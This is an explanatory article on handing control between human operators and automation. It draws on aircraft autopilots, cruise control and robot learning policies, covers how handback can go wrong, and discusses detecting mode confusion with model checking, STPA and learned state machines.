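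| Who has control | Only the human asks | Only the automation asks | Both ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human keeps it | Human keeps it | Automation gets it |
| Automation | Human gets it with probability p | Automation keeps it | Human gets it |

As in the pilots' exchange, neither party can hand over control unless the other agrees. Only the human can try to take control without the automation's agreement, and the attempt may fail. The papers' term for this is "stochastic override."

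However, p means something different in each paper. In the first, p is how likely the human is to override, which depends on factors such as attention and trust. In *Flip-Team*, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, which depends on factors such as interface delays. The equations are the same, but an engineer would need to know which probability is low, because an alert might help with an inattentive operator but wouldn't fix a slow connection.

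The main result is easy to derive. Suppose that human control would save an amount D in future costs, that a takeover costs the human h in effort and attention, and that the automation's part in an agreed transfer costs a. An attempt to override is worth making when its expected saving covers its cost:

p × D ≥ h

An agreed transfer is certain to succeed but costs a more. Overriding alone is therefore the cheaper of the two when

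(1 − p) × D ≤ a

Both conditions can hold only if p is at least h / (h + a). In the first paper's test, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, so p must be at least 0.6. With those values and p at 0.7, overriding alone is best when D is between about 0.43 and 0.67. Below this range the automation should keep control, and above it the two sides should agree on a transfer.

The rule fails when p is below the threshold. The proof in *Flip-Team* compares an agreed transfer with an override but not with doing nothing. An agreed transfer is worthwhile whenever D exceeds h + a, which is 0.5 here. But if p is 0.3, the rule as the first paper explains it leaves the automation in control until D reaches 1. The same paper describes its simulated human asking to override early in the task, when p was 0.3, although its threshold rules this out.

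The tests involved no people. In the first, a simulated drone descended to a target height, with the human represented by a controller that corrected errors quickly but at greater cost. Over 1,000 runs, the switching rule had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the "human" always had control and 45.6 when the automation did. These are reductions of 6 and 11 percent, although the paper's conclusion gives 35 and 47 percent. A simpler rule that called in the human whenever the drone was far from its target did worst, at 55.3, which is a warning against switching on error alone. Control changed hands an average of 1.8 times during the three-second task, but a real operator could hardly work out what was happening even once in that time.

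*Flip-Team* also simulated a car keeping to its lane for three seconds. The worst-case cost measure was 219.8 with switching, 270.2 with the automation always in control and 222.5 with the human always in control, so switching was only about 1 percent better than leaving the human to drive. In this test, p was 0.6, below the threshold of 0.67 for the costs used. By the paper's own reasoning, overriding alone could therefore never have been the best choice, so the test shows little about stochastic override. In a second, more abstract test that varied p, overriding became worthwhile at about 0.68, and at 0.9 it was the best choice in 32 of 40 steps.

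Banik and Hovakimyan plan experiments with real operators and suggest estimating p from how often a person steps in. A system could then alert someone who had become unlikely to intervene. Both rules, though, depend on each side knowing who has control. The two sailors at the McCain's helm and lee helm could not have used them, because neither knew which row of the table applied.

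## What goes wrong when control returns to the automation?

When operators hand control back, they know the scene well because they have been steering the machine themselves. But they may not know what target the automation has stored or what it will do first, and the automation may have no record of what they did. Bumpless transfer can keep the command from jumping, but it does not correct a wrong target.

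### Old targets and old plans

Degani's cruise control returned to its stored 40 mph by itself. A driver can cause the same problem by pressing "resume". Suppose a driver sets 70 mph on a motorway, brakes for an exit, and presses "resume" ten minutes later on a road with a 40 mph limit. Ordinary cruise control will accelerate towards 70. If the driver pressed "set" instead, the car would hold its current speed.

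An autopilot can engage in a mode the pilot did not intend. Many autopilots start in a basic mode that holds the current heading and vertical speed unless the pilot has selected something else, so a descending aircraft keeps descending. At Nagoya, the pilots may have wanted the autopilots to help them descend, but both autopilots engaged in go-around mode, which was already active.

A robot's old plan may be an action chunk, a sequence of actions that its policy predicted all at once. Suppose an operator takes over while the robot is reaching for a cup, moves the cup 20 centimetres, and returns control. If the old chunk is still in the queue, the robot will reach for the cup's old position. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) tested two-armed robots with a policy that predicts 100 actions at a time and carries out 30 per second, so a full chunk could last more than three seconds.

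In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) prevent this on a single robot arm by discarding all pending plans at both takeover and handback. The arm then holds its position until the policy has made a new plan from current images. Their larger mobile robot also replans before it resumes.

*Imagining Recovery* (2026) describes software that keeps part of the old plan after an automatic recovery. Some of the policies it works with output changes in position, so repeating steps could move the arm twice as far. The software therefore hands back only the steps that have not yet run. Another policy, X-VLA, keeps its own estimate of the arm's state, which the software must reset after moving the arm. The software also cuts off X-VLA's remaining steps at the first command to close the gripper, so the robot does not grasp something based on an old image.

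An old plan is safe to keep only if the scene still matches it. In one set of simulated tests, the software restored the scene by writing object positions directly into the simulator, which can't be done in a real kitchen.

### What the policy missed

A new plan can still be wrong if the current image does not show what the operator did. Suppose an operator takes over from a cooking robot, adds salt to the soup, and hands back control. The soup looks the same, so a policy that uses only current images may add salt again. A policy with a record of its own actions could be even more likely to repeat the step, because that record shows no salt being added. The policy on Ai and colleagues' single arm bases each plan on two successive observations, so it has no lasting record of a takeover.

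Policies can lose track of a task even when nobody intervenes. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 failed runs of a VLA in simulated kitchens. It estimates that the VLA chose the wrong target in 24 percent of failures and lost track of the order or progress of the task in 19 percent. In one run, a robot told to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and then stir started stirring while the second piece was still on the counter. These failures suggest that a policy may not work out which steps remain in a task that somebody else has partly completed, although the runs do not measure errors after handback.

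The operator may also leave the robot or the objects in positions that the training data do not cover. Yu and colleagues designed ARMADA's rewinding partly to avoid this, by keeping the robot and the scene close to situations the policy already handles. They report that the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds with ARMADA, compared with 8.8 points with Sirius. However, ARMADA needed more intervention than Sirius in the first round because of the rewinding.

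In Shen and colleagues' system, an AI model, rather than a person, takes over from the robot's policy and hands back control. Asked to fetch a tool for peeling a cucumber, the robot picked up a knife. The supervising model reworded the instruction to name the peeler, but the robot still delivered the knife. The supervisor then moved the gripper to the peeler and returned control, and the policy finished the task. This was a good position for the handover because the peeler was now the easiest object to reach.

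### How often robots change hands

Engineers now routinely pass control back and forth with robots while training them. In human-gated imitation learning, an operator watches a policy run, takes over when it is about to fail, and hands back control after correcting the problem. Engineers then retrain the policy on the corrections. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, includes a mode for this. According to the *LeRobot documentation*, operators can repeat the cycle as often as necessary in one run, which continues from wherever they leave the robot.

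Ai and colleagues had three operators each supervise 75 attempts to hang up a mug, and 45 to 60 percent of the attempts needed at least one takeover. Across all eight tasks in the study, the number of takeovers per attempt fell by 63.4 percent over four rounds. Operators who rarely take over will also have less practice at handing control back.

After retraining, the policies succeeded in 93.9 percent of attempts on average, up from 25.6 percent. But the policies made these attempts alone from the beginning, so the results do not show how often a policy succeeded when it resumed after a person had intervened. Zhu and colleagues' method avoids handback because the operator completes the attempt after taking over.

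Shen and colleagues come closer to measuring success after an intervention. In a separate check of 35 failed attempts at individual skills, the robot still missed its goal in 22 after the supervisor stepped in. In some of those interventions, the supervisor may only have reworded the instruction, so 22 out of 35 is not a failure rate for handback alone.

They also checked whether intervening spoiled runs that would otherwise have succeeded. If b is the policy's success rate alone, r the share of its successes that survive supervision, and s the share of its failures that supervision rescues, then

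success rate with supervision = b × r + (1 − b) × s

The policy alone succeeded in 115 of 200 scenes. With supervision, it succeeded in 104 of those and in 37 of the other 85, which raised its success rate from 57.5 to 70.5 percent. Chance may explain some of the 11 scenes in which the policy succeeded alone but failed with supervision.

When a policy succeeds more often on its own, supervision can spoil more successes. With the same r and s, a policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time alone would succeed only about 86 percent of the time under supervision. As policies improve, supervisors therefore have to be more careful about intervening and about how they hand back control.

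### Choosing the moment to return control

Tang and Zhi use software to determine when to return control to the policy. While the operator steers, the policy keeps generating actions that the robot does not carry out. The software compares the current camera images with moments from the training data, and compares the generated actions with those recorded at similar moments. It returns control when both match well enough in two successive checks.

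The standard for returning control to the policy is stricter than the standard for leaving it there. On each of the two measures, about 30 percent of moments in successful demonstrations would fail the test for return, but only 5 percent would fail the test for staying. The difference helps prevent control from switching back and forth.

Tang and Zhi tested this on a robot that had to open a box. They moved the box by 5 centimetres during each of ten runs, and counted a handback as correct if it came after the operator had restored the box and guided the gripper to the lid.

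| Method | Correct handbacks, as a share of those due | Correct handbacks, as a share of those made |
|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% |
| AutoIntervene without the action check | 56% | 56% |
| RND-DAgger, long wait before handback | 75% | 12% |
| RND-DAgger, short wait before handback | 0% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 0% | It made none |

The second row shows that checking the scene is not enough, because the box can look right before the policy's next movement is right. RND-DAgger did badly because it uses the same unfamiliarity threshold to give the operator control and to hand it back to the policy, so a small increase in unfamiliarity after handback could return control to the operator at once. LazyDAgger kept the operator in control because the policy's actions still differed too much from the operator's.

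This is the most direct test of handback among these studies, but it covers only one stage of one task, and Tang and Zhi were testing their own method. It also measures the timing of each handback, not whether the policy then succeeded. In another run, where the task was to take apart a pegged object, control went to the operator and back twice, so the first handback had not resolved the problem.

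### Handback that nobody requested

AutoIntervene's software decides when to return control from the operator to the policy. It makes 30 checks per second while the operator is in control, so the two acceptable checks in a row needed to return control take less than a tenth of a second. The operator might feel the change because the arms they are holding start to follow the policy's commands, but Tang and Zhi do not report whether operators noticed.

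In Ai and colleagues' system, operators take control by touching a grip and return it by letting go. To keep a brief loss of contact from returning control, the software waits 0.5 seconds on the single arm and 0.3 seconds on the mobile robot. But it treats a disconnected sensor, or touch data more than half a second old, as a released grip. If the sensor's cable came loose, the policy could resume within about a second while the operator was still holding on, unless another control was active. Ai and colleagues do not report this happening. It would be safer for a robot arm to hold still when the sensor fails.

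Operators can also let go too soon. A driver might press the lane-centring button and release the wheel while the system is still on standby because it cannot detect the lane markings. At 70 mph, the car travels about 31 metres every second with nobody steering. A robot arm can hold its position while the policy prepares a plan, but a moving car cannot, so the driver needs to keep steering until the car indicates that its automation has engaged.

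### When the connection fails

A remote operator can lose control without releasing the controls. In *Prompt2Auto*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that continues the operator's task when this happens. The task was drawing on a whiteboard, a simplified stand-in for remote surgery.

The operator first drew a complete treble clef through the robot, and the software learned the movement from that one example. The operator then began a second clef beside the first, and the researchers cut the network connection. The software predicted the remaining strokes and adjusted them for the new size and angle, and the robot finished the drawing.

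The software learns how the pen moves at each step relative to its starting point, so it can continue the same shape elsewhere on the board. If it has learned several shapes, it compares the unfinished drawing with each one and chooses the closest. In another experiment, the operator dragged the arm through part of a letter and let go, and the robot completed the letter. If the operator had let go just to rest, the robot would also have started moving.

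Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a short unfinished movement may fit more than one skill, and suggest asking the user for more input. A disconnected operator cannot answer, so the robot would have to stop or guess. The stopping rule is also a poor safeguard, because high uncertainty alone would not stop the robot. The pen's distance from the end of the demonstrated movement must also meet a condition. Yang and colleagues propose using uncertainty to restrict the robot's actions, but did not test this.

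The treble clef test shows that the robot can complete a familiar shape on a still surface. This is weak evidence that it could take over in surgery, where tissue moves and the operator may have been about to do something different. The robot also finished the shape alone, so the test did not cover giving control back to the operator if the connection came back halfway through.

Drones usually follow a fixed plan when they lose their radio link. Many climb to a preset height, fly back to their take-off point and land. Pilots can learn this plan before the flight, and the drone does not have to infer their intentions. But the plan depends on stored values that may be out of date. The take-off point may have been a boat that has since moved, or the preset height may be lower than a nearby building. Some drones also stay in this mode after the link returns, until the pilot selects another. A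 pilot who sees the video come back may wrongly believe that normal control has returned too.

### Remedies

The studies tested some remedies directly, while others remain proposals or design choices:

| Remedy | Main problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discard old actions and replan | The robot acts on an old scene | Ai and colleagues use it but do not compare it with keeping the old plan |
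| Rewind and restore the scene | The policy resumes in an unfamiliar state | Yu and colleagues found smaller training gains without it |
| Check the scene and proposed actions | Control returns too early | Tang and Zhi found better timing than with older methods |
| Preview the first action | The operator does not know what will happen next | Proposal |
| Start slowly | The operator has too little time to stop a wrong movement | Proposal |
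| Require confirmation | Control returns without a request | Pilots use it, but these robot studies did not test it |
| Allow time to cancel | The operator changes their mind | Proposal |

A preview could show the policy's planned movement over the camera image before the robot moves. Tang and Zhi's software already has the proposed actions while the operator is steering, so it could display them without running the policy again. The operator might then see that the arm was about to reach for the salt a second time. But the preview would cover only the next chunk of actions, so it would not show that the policy was going to skip a later step.

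A slow start would give the operator more time to catch such a mistake after handback. If the operator takes one second to react, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 50 centimetres before they can stop it, while an arm moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 10 centimetres. But slowing down could spoil a task that depends on speed, such as tossing an object into a bin. Ai and colleagues blend commands over two seconds when a person takes over the mobile robot, but they don't describe a similar blend when the policy resumes.

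Explicit confirmation is the best protection against a handback that nobody requested, because a fault such as a loose cable cannot supply it. However, a five-second confirmation at each handback would lengthen the mug-hanging task, which lasts about 23 seconds, by more than a fifth.

A cancellation period is quicker for the operator, who only has to act if something looks wrong. But it treats a lack of response as approval, so it is a poor choice when the connection may have failed. Ai and colleagues' half-second release delay already works as a cancellation period, because touching the grip again keeps the operator in control. That gives the operator enough time to recover from a slipped hand, but not to study a plan.

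For a robot that can hold still, a preview followed by confirmation and a slow start would address most of these problems, though this would take more time. A car cannot wait in the same way, but it can show the stored speed before the driver presses "resume".

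## Can mode confusion be found before an operator meets it?

Engineers can find some causes of mode confusion during design. They describe the machine and the operator's mental model as two state machines, then use a program to search for events after which the two disagree. This method works for the software that decides who controls a robot, because engineers wrote its modes. The method cannot list what a learned policy might do in "autonomous" mode.

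### Two state machines side by side

An operator's mental model usually needs fewer states than the machine, because the operator does not have to know everything the machine is doing. Analysts choose something the operator does need to know, run the same events through state machines representing the mental model and the actual machine, and look for a point where the two differ on it.

With Degani's cruise control, the driver needs to know who is controlling the car's speed. Suppose a driver believes that pressing either pedal cancels the cruise control until they press "set" or "resume". This is right for the brake, which takes the car to level 3, but wrong for the accelerator:

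| Event | Machine | Driver's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| The driver switches the system on | Level 2: driver controls speed | Driver controls speed |
| The driver presses "set" at 40 mph | Level 5: car holds 40 | Car holds 40 |
| The driver presses the accelerator | Level 4: driver overrides | Driver controls speed |
| The driver lifts off, and the car slows to 40 | Level 5: car holds 40 | Driver controls speed |

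The last event is the transition that causes the mismatch. Before it, the two columns match on who controls the speed, no matter how long the driver presses the accelerator.

Degani himself forgot that the cruise control was engaged. Andre and Degani showed that levels 2 and 4 look the same to a driver who does not remember whether it is engaged, so analysts can find the risk of this mistake without guessing what drivers think.

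Designers can use the same reasoning to test a repair. A light showing that the cruise control is engaged would distinguish level 4 from level 2. But levels 2 and 3 would still look alike, even though pressing "resume" at level 3 returns the car to its stored speed and at level 2 there is no speed to resume. Displaying the stored speed instead would distinguish levels 2 and 3 but not levels 3 and 4, so the car needs both indications.

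Andre and Degani's framework, Ofan, describes a system as five parts that run at the same time: the environment, the operator's task, the controls, the displays and the machine. An event in one part can change the state of the others. Because Ofan models the displays separately from the machine, analysts can spot different machine states that look the same to the operator.

### Design features that invite confusion

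In 1997, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson and her colleagues published a list of design features that make mode confusion likely. Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, attribute six categories to them:

| Design feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterminism | Nobody can predict the next mode, even with complete knowledge of the rules | A specification allows two next modes without choosing between them |
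| Inconsistent behaviour | The same input can have different results, depending on something hidden | Pulling the 737 MAX's control column stopped other automatic trim but not MCAS |
| Operator authority limits | The machine may ignore or restrict an input | The A300's autopilot disabled the pilots' trim switches |
| Indirect mode changes | The mode changes without the operator selecting it | Cruise control resumes its stored speed |
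| Unintended side effects | An action also changes something else | Selecting autonomous mode in Uber's test car switched off Volvo's braking |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The operator cannot see what the machine is doing | The car had no light for an engaged cruise control |

Designers sometimes have good reasons to include these features. Pilots want altitude capture to change the mode for them, and a limit on the operator's authority can prevent a crash. Analysts can use the list to decide where to look, but it does not show that anyone will be confused.

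Software teams might not otherwise look for these features. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues argue in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design* that designers focus on how software turns inputs into outputs and on its internal technical details.

Leveson and Palmer (1997) proposed describing the software's outward behaviour in a formal notation that people can still read and review. They then searched the description for features likely to cause mistakes. The results could lead to a redesign, a better interface or a change in training.

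### The climb that did not stop

Leveson and Palmer applied this approach by hand to a problem with the MD-88 airliner's autopilot. Rushby (2002) later analysed the same problem automatically in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. In model checking, software searches every state a system can reach.

The problem first appeared in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot to level off there. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched to its altitude capture mode, which disarmed the setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the wheel that selects the rate of climb. The autopilot left capture mode and climbed at the new rate, with nothing to stop it at 5,000 feet.

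"Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as they flew through 5,000 feet. It had armed and then disarmed. The only sign that the aircraft was vulnerable was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small window. The crew levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its vertical mode and whether altitude capture was armed. His pilot's mental model had only one, which was whether the aircraft would level off at the selected altitude. The software found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer:

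| Event | Autopilot | Will it level off? | Pilot's mental model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed mode, capture not armed | No | No |
| The pilot arms capture | Vertical speed mode, capture armed | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture mode, capture not armed | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed mode, capture not armed | No | Yes |

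This was a rediscovery, since Rushby already knew about the problem from the simulator study. He also wrote that he had no idea whether his description accurately represented the real autopilot.

The search was more useful for testing repairs. Leveson and Palmer had suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached the altitude and began to hold it. Rushby used the software to test this change and found that a pilot who stopped the climb early by selecting altitude hold would also disarm capture. If the pilot then resumed the climb, it would again have no altitude limit. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this, although they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals.

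After undoing that part of the repair, Rushby found another disagreement. A pilot who pressed the capture button a second time would expect to cancel the levelling off, but if the autopilot was already in capture mode, the aircraft would level off anyway. He changed the design so that the button did nothing in that mode, and the software then found no errors in any of the seven reachable states.

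That result depends on the pilot knowing when the button will not work, because Rushby made the same change to the pilot's mental model. A pilot who did not know this could still press it and be surprised.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any time. When the pilot checked a light showing whether capture was armed before each action, the software found no disagreement after any action. But real pilots often miss mode displays. The check also did not cover wrong beliefs held between actions, which Rushby considered unimportant. A pilot who wrongly believes that capture is armed may do nothing while the aircraft climbs through its target altitude, and this version of the check would not detect that error of omission.

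### Checking a standard for cruise control

Byrnes and Sturton applied model checking to the 2018 international standard for adaptive cruise control. They wrote four of Leveson's categories as logical rules, and software then listed every violation. For example, the rule against indirect mode changes was that the mode stays the same if the driver does nothing.

It found 116, of which 46 were cases of nondeterminism, 38 of inconsistent behaviour, 24 of indirect mode changes and eight of limits on the driver's authority. Many came from gaps in the standard's text. For example, if the car ahead slows just as the driver presses "cancel", the standard does not specify whether the system should follow that car or go to standby. Byrnes and Sturton suggest that system errors should take priority, then the driver's inputs, then changes on the road.

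A manufacturer has to fill such gaps, so a particular car may be predictable. But two manufacturers may fill them differently, which could confuse a driver who changes cars.

Byrnes and Sturton simulated a driver between two other cars to see which violations could be dangerous. The driver acted correctly for the mode they believed the car was in, then corrected the mistake 1.5 seconds later. A violation counted as dangerous if this confusion could cause a crash from a starting condition that an unconfused driver could handle. By this test, 62 of the 116 violations were dangerous, including all eight authority limits.

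The simulated cars started 4.5 metres apart, at speeds of up to 40 metres per second. At the top speed, that is a gap of about a tenth of a second, much closer than people should drive. The 62 are therefore best treated as problems to investigate, because the calculation does not show how likely any of them is to cause a crash.

### Starting from unsafe actions

People carry out System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) by reasoning about who controls what. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that the method covers accidents in which parts of a system interact unsafely although none has failed. This fits mode confusion well, because the automation often works exactly as its designers intended.

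Each controller, whether a person or a computer, has a process model, which is its working picture of the thing it controls. An operator's mental model is one example. Thomas (2018) describes how controllers form this picture from feedback and other information, and then choose actions that fit it. An analyst looks for four kinds of unsafe control action and asks what wrong belief could lead to each. For a pilot controlling thrust during a landing approach, the answers might include these:

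| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Not doing something that is needed | The pilot does not add thrust as the speed falls | The autothrottle will add it |
| Doing something harmful | The pilot adds full thrust when the tail is set for a steep climb | The aircraft is in trim |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pilot waits for a speed protection to act | It will act in time |
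| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The pilot stops moving the thrust levers forward | The autothrottle has taken over |

The analyst then looks for the source of the belief and writes a requirement to remove it. In the first row, the source might be a safeguard that works in nearly every mode. The requirement could be that the safeguard works in every mode, or that the aircraft warns the crew when the safeguard is unavailable.

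*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts STPA to confusion between human and automated controllers. It uses the Boeing 777's autopilot to illustrate how analysts can identify and prevent inappropriate feedback and mode confusion. The NTSB had already criticised the complexity of the 777's automation after the 2013 Asiana crash, so the example is weak evidence that STPA would have exposed such a problem before an accident did.

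STPA does not require a simulator or detailed model, so a team can start while the design is still easy to change. In *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems*, Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025) use it even earlier, to compare ways of dividing responsibilities between a pilot and the automation of a proposed rotorcraft. But unlike model checking, STPA depends on analysts to think of the relevant scenarios, and it cannot guarantee that they haven't missed any.

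### When the controller is a neural network

Engineers can check modes such as autonomous, paused, blended and manual in the software around a learned policy, without knowing how the policy works.

An engineer can avoid making assumptions about the policy by modelling it as a component that may send any command at any time. Rushby's model also allowed more than the real system could do, including physically impossible sequences such as an aircraft reaching an altitude before coming near it. If a model with this extra behaviour never reaches a forbidden state, the real system won't either, provided the rest of the model is accurate. If the search shows that no policy command reaches the motors in manual mode, that result still holds after engineers retrain the policy.

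The same kind of search could have exposed a problem in Ai and colleagues' handback system, whose software treats a disconnected touch sensor as a released grip. If the model allows the sensor to disconnect at any moment, the search will find a path on which the policy resumes while the operator is still holding on.

Rushby also suggests checking a mental model learned on one machine against a different machine, to show what conversion training should cover. This would help robot operators too. In Collier and colleagues' experiment, letting go of the joystick stopped the robot, but in SAPS, letting go gives the policy full control. An operator who moved from one to the other would have a wrong mental model the first time they let go.

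Blended control is harder to check usefully. If the policy may send any command, the search will always find cases where the policy cancels the operator's input, unless the blending rule prevents this. These cases show a real limit on the operator's authority, but not when the operator will encounter it.

The comparison does not work in autonomous mode, because engineers have no list of the policy's states to use for the machine's side. STPA is still of some use, because an analyst can ask what would happen if the operator wrongly believed that the robot would stop for a hand. But analysts cannot tell from this question when the policy would fail to stop.

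### Learning a state machine from behaviour

Software can build a state machine by observing how a system responds to inputs. One method, L*, feeds the system chosen sequences of inputs and records the outputs. If the system responds identically after two different sequences to every further input tried, the software treats both sequences as reaching the same state. It then tests the state machine on new sequences, often random ones, and revises it when it predicts the wrong output.

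Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, use this method for human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and computers jointly control physical equipment. They learned a model of the human instead of the machine, using a simulated driver who adjusted the car's speed to stay a safe distance behind another car. The driver was built with ACT-R, a psychological theory implemented in software.

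The software divided the time gap between the cars into four levels. It used the simulated driver's responses to learn a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each gap level in each state. A second program then searched for a supervisor strategy that would keep the car from passing through the one ahead, whatever the driver did within the learned model. The resulting supervisor had three modes: leaving the driver alone, prompting the driver to check the gap again, and taking over and braking.

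The guarantee covers only behaviour in the learned model, which always gives the same response to the same sequence of inputs, although people vary. The researchers added the timing by hand. They proposed checking the strategy against the full simulated driver and relearning the model after any failure, but had not yet done so, and they tested no real drivers. The learned model does not represent which mode the driver thinks the supervisor is in, so on its own it cannot detect mode confusion.

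In a published extract from the simulation, three rows are entirely in the mode where the automation does not intervene. The car should follow the driver's chosen acceleration in that mode, but in two of the rows it does not. In one of those two, the driver chose to slow down and the car sped up. The columns may record slightly different moments, which could explain the mismatch, but a real driver who felt this would probably think the automation had taken over.

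Learning a state machine of a robot policy would be harder. The policy's inputs are camera images, which engineers would have to sort into a manageable number of groups, and small differences within a group might change what the robot does. Random sampling could also produce different movements from the same inputs, which basic L* does not allow. Other versions can learn probabilities, but they still need enough runs to observe rare actions. A learned model might summarise the policy's common behaviour well, but it would not list all its modes.

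### Whose mental model?

Rushby argues that comparing two state machines can reveal designs likely to cause errors, even though the analyst has to construct one of them, the operator's mental model. He accepts that nobody can read that model directly, but says the comparison requires only a plausible one, not that of any particular person. Analysts can take one from training material or ask human factors specialists to suggest it.

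A mental model based on training material works well for finding mode confusion when the material leaves something out. Boeing's manual did not mention MCAS, so a model based on the manual would not have included it. Barshi and colleagues compare the 737 MAX's trim system with what a pilot could know, and show that the pilot could not predict whether pulling back on the column would stop the nose-down trim. They did this after the accidents, but argue that designers could do the same during development. Designers would have had the necessary information about MCAS.

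The manual is a poor guide to what pilots have forgotten or never understood. In Sarter and Woods's study, 13 of 20 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle worked during takeoff. An analyst could use that finding to build a second mental model, in which pulling back the thrust levers is always enough to reduce power, and run the search again. Rushby also mentions removing rules that people rarely use from the trained model, to bring it closer to the models real operators hold.

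These replies answer much of the objection when the search finds a problem, because the designer can examine the sequence of events and judge whether it is realistic. They are weaker when the search finds nothing, because the operator may have a mistaken belief that nobody included, and the method does not cover distraction or difficulty remembering the right rule under stress. The objection applies less to Andre and Degani's test for states that look alike, which depends on what the machine displays rather than on a guess about the operator.

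### Comparison with simulator tests

Test pilots in a simulator behave more like airline pilots than a one-variable mental model does. But they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences, while a model checker can try every sequence in its simplified model. On the MD-88, the problem occurred only if the pilot changed the climb after capture had begun. Many flights could pass without this happening, but the model checker found the problem in less than a second.

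Even so, the simulator study found the problem first. The main evidence that model checking finds problems nobody knew about comes from Rushby's check of the repair Leveson and Palmer proposed, and from work on the cruise control standard. Neither Rushby nor Byrnes and Sturton tested their new findings on people. Simulator tests can also show things that a search over modes cannot, such as how many pilots notice a change and how quickly they recover.

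Simulator tests can also miss problems, because they cover only the scenarios somebody chose. Boeing's tests for the 737 MAX left out the alarms that accompanied a faulty sensor. A model checker could supply sequences that the test designers had not considered. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) pair model checking with simulated agents to find automation surprises early in design.

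For a robot with a learned policy, it makes sense to check the supervisory modes first, because searching them takes little effort and can cover them all. Trials with real operators can then focus on the policy's behaviour in autonomous and blended modes. When an operator is surprised in a trial, engineers can ask what the operator expected and add that belief to the next search.
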